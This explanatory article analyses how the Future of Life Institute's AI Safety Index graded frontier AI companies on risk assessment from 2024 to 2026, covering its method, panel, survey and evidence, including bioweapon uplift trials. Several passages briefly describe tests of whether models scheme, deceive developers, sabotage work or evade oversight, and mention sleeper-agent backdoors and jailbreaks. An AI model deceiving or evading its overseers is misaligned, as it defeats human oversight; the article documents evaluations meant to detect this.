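# How frontier AI companies scored on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, 2024–2025

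## The grades and how the panel gives them

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published it since December 2024. Outside experts grade each company from A+ to F in six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing. Risk Assessment covers how well a company tests its flagship model for serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and how far it lets outsiders check. The Risk Assessment grades from the first three editions are below. The number beside each letter is the domain score, the average of the reviewers' grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

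| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.5) | B (3.18) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.2) | B (3.00) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.10) | C- (1.8) | C+ (2.68) |
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | D+ (1.55) | F (0.35) | D+ (1.50) |
| Meta | D+ (1.50) | D (1.0) | D (1.18) |
| xAI | F (0) | F (0) | D (1.18) |
| DeepSeek | not in the index | F (0) | D (1.00) |
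| Alibaba Cloud | not in the index | not in the index | D (1.00) |

The first column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and the second and third come from the Summer and Winter editions of its *AI Safety Index* (2025). Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, Meta makes Llama and xAI makes Grok. The other three companies are Chinese. Zhipu AI changed its name to Z.ai before the third edition.

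A fourth edition, covering nine companies, followed in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ in Risk Assessment, with OpenAI scoring highest of the three. Meta has a D+, xAI has a D-, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have an F.

### What FLI wants from the index

FLI was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 staff in the United States and Europe, according to *AI Safety Index Released*, the press release for the first edition (Hardin, 2024). FLI's president is Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. Companies compete to release better models, and a company that spends months on safety tests may lose ground to one that does not. Future of Life Institute (2025) warned that this can start a race to the bottom, and said it convened the panel to improve incentives. In the summary of the 2026 edition, Future of Life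 Institute (2026) wrote more bluntly that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

It is hard to tell whether the pressure works. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously. He claimed in an Axios news story on the 2026 edition, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that FLI's survey of the companies was already affecting their internal discussions. Tegmark heads the organisation that publishes the index, so his remarks are weak evidence.

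### The six indicators

FLI groups its evidence under headings it calls indicators, each covering one practice. Risk Assessment has six, of which three concern a company's own tests and three concern work by outsiders. Reviewers read the evidence on all six and give one letter grade for the domain, rather than grading each indicator. FLI adopted the list below in July 2025 and kept it in December.

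Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model can help cause serious harm, or can act deceptively or autonomously. FLI's priority areas in July 2025 were biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking, the automation of AI research, and behaviour that suggests deception or misaligned goals. The evidence comes mostly from model cards (some companies call them system cards), which companies publish with a model to report its abilities and safety tests. FLI staff also rated how much detail each company gave, from a bare statement that tests took place to an extensive account of each test.

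Elicitation is the set of methods testers use to draw out a model's full ability. They can give the model tools such as a code interpreter, train it further on the task, or let it try many times. If a model solves a certain hacking problem once in twenty attempts on average, it will probably fail a single attempt and look harmless. The chance of at least one success rises to about 46 percent with twelve independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹²) and about 79 percent with thirty. (Twelve and thirty are the numbers of attempts that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for hacking challenges in the July 2025 evidence.) Testers can also use a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, to see what the model could do if its safeguards failed. FLI's indicator covers how openly a company describes these choices, because a low test result means little to readers who don't know how hard the testers tried.

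A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment in which one group attempts a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with ordinary resources such as the internet, and another group has the model as well. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. FLI gives companies more credit for using realistic tasks, publishing their methods and testing a model without safety filters.

The first outside check is independent review of safety evaluations, in which a company hires experts to verify that it ran its own tests as described, and to judge whether the tests were good enough and whether the company read the results correctly. The second is pre-deployment external testing, in which outside organisations run their own tests on the model before its release. FLI records who they were, how long they had, which version of the model they could access, who paid them and whether they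 could publish freely. The third is bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. For this indicator, FLI is mainly interested in weaknesses in the model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and much less in ordinary software flaws.

The 2024 edition also had six indicators, but two were different. Post-deployment researcher access covered schemes that let outside researchers study a model after release, and pre-development risk assessments covered forecasts of dangerous capabilities that a company makes before it trains a large model. In July 2025 FLI replaced both with elicitation and independent review. Elicitation was not wholly new, since the 2024 evidence already had a row on whether companies had tested a helpful-only model. FLI also wrote in July that the domain covers assessments companies have carried out, not commitments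 they have made. That may be why it dropped pre-development assessments, because the 2024 entries for Anthropic and OpenAI under that indicator were promises in policy documents.

### From evidence to letter

FLI's staff first choose the companies, mainly by the strength of their models, and then collect what each company has published, along with benchmark results, press reports and outside research. For the first edition, this took from May to November 2024. FLI also sends the companies a survey on matters they seldom publish. The survey had 85 questions in 2024 and 34 in each of the two 2025 editions, and many companies did not answer it.

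Staff then arrange the material in grading sheets, one for each domain, with a column for each company and links to the sources. The panel receives these sheets and a short grading scale. Reviewers had fifteen days in July 2025 and ten days in December 2025, when the sheets ran to about seventy pages across the six domains. Not every reviewer graded every domain. At least four reviewers graded each domain in 2024, and FLI required at least three for December 2025. The July 2025 edition has no stated minimum, but if reviewers gave only ordinary letter grades, Zhipu AI's score of 0.35 is probably the average of two, four or six grades, since three or five could not produce it.

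Each reviewer gives each company a letter grade in each domain and can add comments. FLI sets no weights for the indicators. FLI converts the letters to numbers on the scale American universities use (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, with a plus or minus worth about a third of a grade) and averages them. The overall grade is the plain average of the six domain grades, so Risk Assessment counts for a sixth.

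In an invented example, four reviewers grade a company that has published detailed dangerous capability evaluations but has never paid for an independent review. The first cares most about the company's own tests and gives a B (3.0). The second likes the tests but notes the lack of an uplift trial, and gives a B- (2.7). The third thinks a company's account of its own tests is worth little until someone else has checked it, and gives a C+ (2.3). The fourth weighs all six indicators about equally and gives a B- (2.7). The four grades average 2.675.

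FLI calls the values "grade boundaries", and all 21 pairs of letter and score in the table above fit a rule of rounding down, in which a company gets the highest letter whose value its score has reached. Under that rule, the invented company gets a C+, even though the value nearest its average is 2.7, a B-. If reviewer three had also given a B-, the average would have been 2.775 and the letter a B-, with no change in the evidence.

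The same thing happened to Anthropic, whose 2.67 in December 2024 was graded C+, 0.03 short of a B-, and to Google DeepMind, which missed by 0.02 a year later. If scores were rounded to the nearest letter, seven of the 21 grades would be one step higher. The rule can also make a change look larger or smaller than it is. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, and its overall grade dropped from C+ to C. Anthropic's Risk Assessment score fell by 0.17 between the first two editions, nearly six times as much, but the company kept its C+. The numerical scores are a better guide than the letters, though with so few reviewers a gap of 0.1 may reflect one person's choice between neighbouring letters. That choice affects the average more at the bottom of the scale, where an F is worth 0 and a D- is worth 0.7, more than twice the usual gap.

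For the first edition only, in 2024, FLI told reviewers that it would add a third of a grade step to the average scores of xAI and Zhipu AI because they were smaller companies. FLI later dropped the bonus for simplicity and reported that this did not change the ranking. But the reviewers knew about the planned bonus when they graded, so some may have been a little stricter with those two companies.

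### Three grading scales

FLI wants reviewers to grade against a fixed standard and not against the other companies, and for this it supplies a description of what each letter means. It rewrote the description for every edition. In shortened form:

| Grade | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Detailed understanding of all risks, with likelihoods and outside verification | Very high confidence that tests would catch dangerous capabilities in time | State-of-the-art, reproducible tests with independent review; no potential for serious harm |
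| B | Very rigorous tests in all risk areas, with some outside assurance | High confidence | Robust tests, limited outside review; serious harms well controlled |
| C | Serious effort with notable limitations | Moderate confidence, with worrying gaps | Partial tests, little outside input; serious harms mostly controlled |
| D | Too little to gauge the level of risk | Low confidence | Fragmented tests, no outside review; serious harms poorly controlled |
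| F | No serious engagement | No credible basis for detection | No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled |

The first two scales measure different things. In 2024, a company earned a C for a serious effort with clear limitations. In July 2025, the grade depended on how confident a reader could be that the company's tests would catch a dangerous capability before it did harm. A company could work hard and still leave a reader with little confidence, because nobody yet knows how to test for the danger in question. The same practices could therefore earn a C in December 2024 and a D in July 2025.

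It is unclear how closely reviewers followed the wording of the grade definitions. One July reviewer ranked Anthropic above every other company but wrote that she had very low confidence in timely detection. Under a literal reading of the definitions, that would earn a D at best, whereas Anthropic's average was 2.5.

The change of indicators also makes the editions harder to compare. In the 2024 evidence, Meta had an entry under researcher access because anyone could download its model, and Zhipu AI had one under pre-development assessments because it had told FLI in the survey that it forecast dangerous capabilities before training. The July 2025 edition dropped both entries and added independent review, for which no company had any evidence. Zhipu AI's score then fell by 1.2 and Meta's by 0.5. Some of the decline may reflect newer models with thinner documentation, and some may reflect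 the new questions, but it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed. Comparisons between December 2024 and July 2025 are safest for large differences and for the order of the companies within each edition.

The indicators did not change between July and December 2025, which makes comparing grades from those two editions more reliable, but the grading scale changed again. The December scale adds the control of harm, as distinct from the detection of danger, and a B now requires only limited outside review. FLI also gave reviewers new background material for December. One part explained Chinese regulation so that reviewers would not judge Chinese companies by American habits of voluntary disclosure. Another compared the indicators with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as a reference point and not as a grading rule.

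### Who sits on the panel

Tegmark invited the first panel, and FLI has chosen the members since. The seven reviewers of December 2024 were:

- Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal
- Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University
- David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the Université de Montréal
- Tegan Maharaj, who works on ecological risk and responsible AI at HEC Montréal
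- Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley
- Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode Justice (later Encode)
- Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook

Bengio stepped back before the July 2025 edition for lack of time, and Kasirzadeh paused her participation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads a group on AI alignment at MIT, joined, bringing the panel to six. In December 2025, Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined as the seventh and eighth members. Krueger, Maharaj, Newman, Revanur and Russell served on all three panels.

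FLI keeps individual grades confidential and does not publish who graded which domain. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a score changed because the company changed or because someone new was grading. This uncertainty applies to the higher scores of December 2025.

### Is the examiner independent?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which chooses the companies, the indicators and the judges, is an advocacy organisation. It lists among its activities a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States, launched in February 2026. Axios raised FLI's advocacy as an objection in its story on the 2026 edition, writing that the institute "has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk". It added that the panel includes researchers and advocates "who share significant concerns about advanced AI", and named Russell, Krueger and Maharaj, three of the five long-standing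 members.

The grading sheets also contain FLI's own judgements. In 2024 its staff coloured some cells to mark the best and worst companies on an indicator, and in July 2025 they labelled the detail of each company's tests as high, moderate or minimal. These judgements may be fair, but reviewers could see them when they graded.

Mistral made a different complaint to Axios, that the index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to download. It argued that businesses that adopt such a model can add the safety controls that suit them. Mistral entered the index only in 2026, but Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek also released models this way and could have made the same argument. FLI's July 2025 sheets contain an indirect reply, which is that anyone who can download a model can also retrain it to remove its refusals, so its developer has more reason to test what the model could do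 after such retraining.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI is graded in the index, supported FLI in its early years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The grades show no sign of favour. xAI scored 0 in Risk Assessment in each of the first two editions, and its 1.18 in December 2025 was far below the leading three.

In December 2025, FLI added an indicator that records whether a company has endorsed FLI's own public statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The statement, issued two months earlier, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The indicator is one of ten in the Information Sharing domain, so it does not affect the Risk Assessment grades. It does count toward the overall grade, which means that FLI marks companies partly on their support for its own campaign. The effect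 was probably small, since Z.ai got a C- in that domain even though its leadership had endorsed the statement.

FLI's defence is that it does not give the grades. It picked mostly academics and people from nonprofits to keep out anyone with a stake in the companies, and Tegmark argued in Hardin's press release that the reviewers' "decades of combined experience" are a reason to listen to them. This answers concerns about money better than Axios's concern about shared opinions. FLI partly conceded the point in July 2025, when it wrote that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably influence assessments" and that letting them choose their own weights may make the grades inconsistent. A panel more pessimistic about AI than most experts would probably mark every company down, which would affect the letter grades more than the ranking. The choice of indicators could affect the ranking too, since it rewards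 companies that test for the catastrophic risks FLI worries about most.

The stronger part of the defence is that FLI publishes its full grading sheets in each edition, with links to the sources, so a reader who distrusts the panel can review the same evidence and assign different grades. But the reader cannot find out how much the reviewers disagreed. A C+ could come from four reviewers who all thought a company was middling, or from two who were impressed and two who were not.

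## December 2024: six companies and the problem of undisclosed evidence

Newer models have since replaced the six that the first panel considered, so the evidence below describes only the companies' practice in late 2024. The table shows which dangers each company had tested for, according to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet. Autonomy tests check whether a model can carry out long tasks without human help. Scheming tests check whether a model can deceive its developers to pursue its own goals, and whether it has enough information about its situation to do so.

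| Company and model | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Autonomy | Scheming | Persuasion | Helpful-only model used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI, o1-preview | Yes | Yes | Partly | By outsiders only | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
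| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Cyber tests only |
| xAI, Grok 2 | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The Future of Life Institute revised the report in May 2025, but the grades, scores and evidence for Risk Assessment match those in the original release. The revision corrected a sentence about carbon offsets in another domain.

Google DeepMind covered the most dangers, but it tied with OpenAI at 2.10, well behind Anthropic's 2.67. FLI warned reviewers that the tests might differ in quality, and a "yes" on the sheet could refer to anything from a few paragraphs to a long paper.

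Some of the evidence also came from older models. FLI's main source for Anthropic's tests was a 16-page report on Claude 3 Opus, while the document on Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised its safety tests on one page. Google DeepMind's fullest account, a 29-page paper with a 44-page appendix, covered the first generation of Gemini, while the report on Gemini 1.5 had about four pages on dangerous capabilities. The grades for these two companies therefore reflect their general testing habits as well as what they did for the model named on the sheet.

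### The three companies in the C range

Anthropic's advantage came mostly from outside testing. METR, a nonprofit that studies how well models can act autonomously, and the UK's AI Safety Institute had access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. When Anthropic upgraded the model later in 2024, the UK institute and its US counterpart jointly tested the new version and published 40 pages of results. The panel considered this the most impressive work any company had done with the national institutes. But the institutes tested the model with its safeguards on, so the results are a better guide to what ordinary users could get out of it than to what it could do if the safeguards failed.

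Anthropic had not tested Claude for scheming, although it had published research on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger makes them act harmfully. It studied persuasion only after release. It offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. That programme covered an early version of its next safeguards, and applications closed in August 2024.

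OpenAI gave outside testers several weeks with o1-preview and published their findings in the model's system card. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, tested for scheming, and METR tested autonomy. The panel praised OpenAI for its uplift studies and deception evaluations, but the credit for the deception evaluations belongs largely to Apollo, since the sheet lists no scheming test by OpenAI itself. OpenAI's own autonomy tests were mostly ordinary coding tasks. It offered no bounty for finding weaknesses in its models' behaviour, even though it had signed voluntary White House commitments that included encouraging outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities.

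Google DeepMind paid several outside groups to test Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and let them turn off its safety filters. This access was unusually deep, but Google DeepMind did not name the groups, and FLI could only guess that the British institute was one of them. It was also unclear whether testing without filters amounted to testing a helpful-only model, meaning one not trained to refuse, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may still do so with the filters off. Google DeepMind had also hired professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to predict when dangerous capabilities would appear. The panel credited both Google DeepMind and Anthropic with bug bounties for model vulnerabilities, though Google's excluded jailbreaks.

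Overall, the panel judged that these three tested more rigorously than the rest, but with "notable limitations" that left the risks poorly understood. The 2024 definition of a C also included the phrase "notable limitations."

### What the human studies could show

Four companies had run experiments with people. The designs varied so much that they answered different questions.

Anthropic's was an uplift trial in biology with three groups. One had Claude, one had a helpful-only version of Claude, and one had only Google. The 30 participants came from outside contractors with expertise in the subject, and the trial lasted ten hours. If the groups were equal in size, each had ten people. With so few, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. Failure to find uplift in such a trial would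 have been weak evidence of safety. FLI's source for it was the model card for Claude 3, so it too came from the previous generation. (Anthropic ran the only biology trials with human participants in the next edition's evidence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).)

OpenAI asked 44 experts with PhDs to compare o1-preview's answers to long questions about biological threats with answers from other experts who had used Google. The version of o1-preview it tested had no safety mitigations. The comparison measured how good the model's answers were, but it did not measure uplift, because nobody in the study attempted a task both with and without the model. In a smaller exercise, six biology experts worked on such questions with the model for a week and wrote about the experience. OpenAI also collected 3,000 judgements of whether arguments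 written by AI or by people were more persuasive.

Google DeepMind had no uplift trial, but it ran four persuasion experiments, each with 100 people. They tested whether Gemini could build rapport, manipulate people into taking an action, persuade them to give their money to charity, and convince them of a fact or a lie.

Meta's cyber trial used 62 employee volunteers, half of them experts and half novices. Each attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then another with both the internet and the model. Any improvement on the second challenge could come from practice or from the challenge being easier, rather than from the model. Meta's exercise on chemical and biological weapons avoided this problem by randomly assigning teams to work with or without the model. Each team of two people with low or moderate skill spent six hours planning the major stages of an attack, and experts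 judged the plans.

As described, that is the closest of these studies to a standard controlled trial. FLI complained that Meta's descriptions did not mention removing the model's safeguards. For a downloadable model like Llama, a trial with those safeguards in place could miss much of the danger.

The grading sheet describes the designs of these studies but not their results. Reviewers could follow links to the companies' papers, but on the sheet a trial that found a large uplift looked the same as one that found none. This makes sense if the aim is to grade how companies test, but it means that a good grade in the domain did not show that the model was safe. One reviewer wanted larger, broader trials, as well as standards for how much risk is acceptable. The standards matter as much as the trials, because without them nobody can say how much uplift should stop a release.

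### Who answered the survey

FLI's survey had 85 questions, eleven of them in the risk assessment section. Only xAI and Zhipu AI filled it in. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta emailed links to public documents, and OpenAI declined to share anything.

Some emails were more helpful than others. Meta sent five links, including its paper on Llama 3 and a blog post by Mark Zuckerberg supporting open-source AI. Anthropic's list was longer and covered its policy on scaling up models, its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and its chief executive's testimony to the US Senate. Google DeepMind went through the survey's categories one at a time. Under risk assessment, it cited its papers on dangerous capabilities and its study of the biosecurity risks of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules.

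xAI's answers were frank and sometimes flippant. Asked whether it had an internal body to review the release of powerful models, the company replied "Not E's style", presumably a reference to Elon Musk. On internal audit, a respondent who called himself Dan wrote that he looked around and went to "various random meetings". xAI had no safety team yet but was starting interviews. It did not assess risks before training, and it had not consulted leading experts on any of the six kinds of risk in the survey, which included biological weapons and cyberattacks. It thought that testing for catastrophic capabilities during training did not apply to it, because its models were "not frontier".

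Zhipu AI gave a more favourable account of itself, reporting that it forecast dangerous capabilities and shared detailed safety test results with the government before release. It also reported using the Delphi process, in which experts estimate a risk separately and then revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers. It had consulted experts on cyberattacks and manipulation, but not on biological or chemical weapons or autonomy. It replied to eight questions, including whether it tested models for catastrophic capabilities during training, that the matter was "not convenient to disclose". Of the 50 people in its safety team, 48 worked on content security, the control of what its models may output. This suggests that Zhipu AI's idea of safety was quite different from FLI's.

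Companies that did not engage with the survey lost one grade point in the Transparency & Communication domain, which later became Information Sharing. FLI applied this deduction itself, so it told reviewers not to consider participation when grading that domain. The deduction lowered a company's overall score by about 0.17 points and did not affect its Risk Assessment score.

### Does the index grade disclosure or practice?

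The three companies with the highest Risk Assessment grades had responded to FLI's questions with links or nothing at all, and the company that answered most frankly came last. One could still object that the index rewards companies for what they disclose rather than what they do, but disclosure would have to mean something other than answering FLI's questions.

The objection is stronger when it concerns published evidence. A company that ran excellent tests in secret would have looked the same to the panel as one that ran none. When choosing indicators, FLI also left out safety precautions for which it could not find conclusive evidence of differences between companies, so practices that companies tend to keep private were less likely to count.

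The panel's explanation of xAI's grade shows how closely the grading tied practice to publication. The panel faulted xAI because it "failed to publish any substantive pre-deployment evaluations". Yet xAI had told FLI in the survey that it worked with outsiders before release, and FLI recorded this on the sheet as dangerous-capability testing by Surge and Scale, two companies that supply data to AI developers. xAI still averaged 0, the value of an F and the lowest possible score, so every reviewer who graded it gave it an F.

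xAI's low grade was probably fair, given its own disclosures. The survey question also asked how much access the testers had, but xAI gave only their names. No test, method or result was available to offset the blank entries elsewhere in its column. According to its other answers, xAI had no safety team and had consulted no leading experts on the dangers in question, which makes it hard to believe that it had a serious testing programme it kept secret.

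Zhipu AI's score relative to Meta's is harder to defend. Zhipu AI scored 1.55, and its published safety evaluations for GLM-4 filled one page. Meta scored 1.50, although it had published a 35-page paper on cyber risks, two pages on biological and cyber tests in its Llama 3 paper, and the designs of two human trials. Several of Zhipu AI's entries on the sheet were based only on the survey. For instance, the evidence that it used the Delphi process was a "yes" to a single question, and the evidence of outside testing was the name of one company, Hangzhou NetEase Literature Technology. The panel did describe Zhipu AI's efforts as less comprehensive, but this did not lower its score much.

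The 0.05 gap between Zhipu AI and Meta is very small. The published averages are consistent with a panel of six reviewers for this domain. If there were six, one reviewer giving Zhipu AI a C instead of a C- would account for the whole gap. Reviewers may also have expected more of Meta. FLI told reviewers to hold larger companies and industry leaders to a higher standard, and Meta's decision to let anyone download its model made the gaps in its testing more serious. But even a tie would be odd if published work counted for more than unchecked answers. The problem here is almost the reverse of the original objection, since Meta had disclosed far more that outsiders could check.

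FLI's defence is that it took most of its evidence from public sources, which anyone can check. It labelled the survey answers on the sheet so reviewers could discount them, and it penalised companies for not engaging in order to encourage openness. These choices are reasonable for an organisation with no power to inspect the companies. Disclosure is also part of good practice in risk assessment, since outsiders cannot check tests they don't know about.

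The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had no step in its method for verifying what companies wrote in the survey. FLI says it wants the index to help the public "discern genuine safety measures from empty claims", but unverified answers do little to help with that. Openness can also raise a company's overall ranking. When OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the next edition, FLI's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* attributed the change partly to better transparency, including the information OpenAI had shared for the index. Readers who want to know which company tests best are better off relying on the Risk Assessment evidence that does not carry the survey label.

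### Reactions to the grades

When the index came out, Time asked the companies for comment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not respond, and Time could not reach Zhipu AI. Tegan Maharaj, one of the reviewers, told the magazine that some companies were "not even doing the basics". She thought Zhipu AI, xAI and Meta could improve their risk assessments simply by adopting existing guidelines, and she wanted independent oversight instead of reliance on companies' own tests.

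Stuart Russell, another reviewer, doubted that better testing would be enough. In Hardin's press release, he argued that nothing the companies did gave a "quantitative guarantee of safety". He suspected that no such guarantee was possible for giant systems that are trained on vast amounts of data and whose workings nobody understands. If he is right, no company could have earned an A in 2024, because that grade required a detailed understanding of all risks and their likelihoods.

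John McDermid, who directs the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, reached a similar view from safety engineering. In *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices*, McDermid (2024) said the low scores did not surprise him because the companies' safety frameworks emphasised testing a model after development more than designing it to be safe. For AI systems that control something physical, such as a drone, he recommended layers of protection that do not depend on the AI, so that no single failure can kill anyone. For general-purpose chatbots, he accepted that testing for broad harms was the only realistic approach for now, and he called for a better science of evaluation to support it.

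McDermid's argument about the companies also applies to the index. Five of the six Risk Assessment indicators in 2024 concerned tests or outside scrutiny of existing models. A company that found a way to build safer models from the start would have earned little credit for it in this domain.

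## July 2025: seven companies and the first independent-review test

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, joined the six companies from 2024 in the second edition. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected evidence until 24 June 2025, and the panel finished grading by 9 July. xAI released Grok 4 too late to count, so the panel graded the company on Grok 3. The table is based on FLI's grading sheet. The table's third column gives the number of pages on large-scale dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking.

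| Company and model | Length of model card or technical report | Pages on large-scale dangers | Helpful-only model tested | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 122 pages | 36 | Yes | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research |
| OpenAI, o3 | 31.5 pages | 16 | Yes | UK and US government institutes, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 pages | 8 | Not mentioned | Yes, but not named |
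| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 pages | 1 | Not mentioned | None reported |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | 12.5 pages | 0 | No tests reported | None reported |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 22 pages | 0 | No tests reported | None reported |
| xAI, Grok 3 | None found | 0 | No tests reported | None reported |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for these dangers. Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help with chemical and biological weapons or automate cyberattacks, but gave no details or results. It had published much more about Llama 3.1, including the designs of two human studies, so the thinner documentation for Llama 4 probably explains part of its lower score.

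xAI's launch post for Grok 3 reported no safety evaluations, and neither did DeepSeek's technical report on R1. Zhipu AI's case is odder. The sheet still listed GLM-4 as its flagship model, and the published safety evaluations still filled one page. The 2024 sheet had credited the company with cyber tests of GLM-4, but the July sheet lists none. Zhipu AI's much lower score therefore has no new model to explain it, which leaves the new indicators, the new grading scale or a stricter view of its claims.

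Page counts are a crude measure, partly because Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents each covered two models. Anthropic's 36 pages also exclude a separate 29-page assessment of whether Claude deceives its users, hides goals or sabotages work. FLI called this the first comprehensive assessment of its kind in the industry, and Anthropic had reported no scheming tests in the index's previous edition. Google DeepMind had a separate 45-page paper on whether its models could evade oversight, and released the tests for others to use.

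FLI staff rated how detailed each company's tests were for four kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI research and scheming. Google DeepMind matched or exceeded OpenAI on all four, yet it scored 1.8 for risk assessment and OpenAI scored 2.2. Neither had run an uplift trial, so the difference probably came from elicitation and outside testing, where OpenAI had disclosed far more.

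The labels could also mislead. FLI credited Anthropic with highly detailed tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but all ten evaluations on the sheet concern biology. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that it ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests itself and relied on government partners for them.

### How hard the testers tried

Anthropic and OpenAI tested helpful-only models and reported how many attempts the models had. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned neither helpful-only models nor repeated attempts. If one of their models did badly on a test, a reader could not tell whether it lacked the ability, refused to help or had too few attempts.

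One of Anthropic's virology tests shows how the number of attempts a model gets can affect a risk assessment. Anthropic treated a score below 50 percent as evidence that a model was below its danger threshold and a score above 80 percent as evidence that it had crossed it. On one task, Claude Opus 4 scored 72 percent with five attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, its score with one attempt would be about 22 percent. A company that allowed only one attempt could therefore have ruled out the danger, while Anthropic had to investigate further because its result fell between the two cutoffs.

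Repeated attempts can serve different purposes. For multiple-choice questions on biology, OpenAI had o3 answer 32 times and used the most common answer. This method would miss a correct answer that came up only once, but a novice with 32 conflicting answers would not know which to trust either. A hacker, by contrast, can usually see whether an attack worked, so one success in twelve attempts is enough.

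No company reported training its model further on a dangerous task to see how capable it could become. FLI considers such training part of good elicitation, especially in biology. OpenAI told FLI that it had run its evaluations on an earlier version of the model and then confirmed the automated results on the final one, so it is unclear whether it repeated any of the tests that needed human experts.

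### Anthropic's bioweapons trial

Anthropic had the only human uplift trial on the July sheet. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited the participants through two outside firms, and Deloitte graded the plans on how well they covered the key steps.

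The sheet describes this design but omits the result. According to Anthropic, the control group scored 25 percent on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42 percent. Every participant made critical errors.

Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

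The trial could show that Claude helped, but it had too few people to measure precisely how much. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either side of both averages. If those margins are standard deviations of individual scores, the 38-point gap is nearly three standard deviations and very unlikely to be due to chance. On the same assumption, with nine people in each group, a rough 95 percent range for the uplift is 1.7 to 3.7 times. That range includes 2.8, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass.

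The trial could not have reached the upper threshold, a fivefold uplift. The control group averaged 25 percent, so even perfect plans from everyone with Claude would have given only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic also had an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but the trial could not have reached that either if it meant the difference between the two averages, which could be at most 0.75.

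Anthropic called text-based trials much weaker proxies for real situations, in which an attacker needs materials, persistence and practical skill as well as a good plan. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, all from the July sheet, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

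Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

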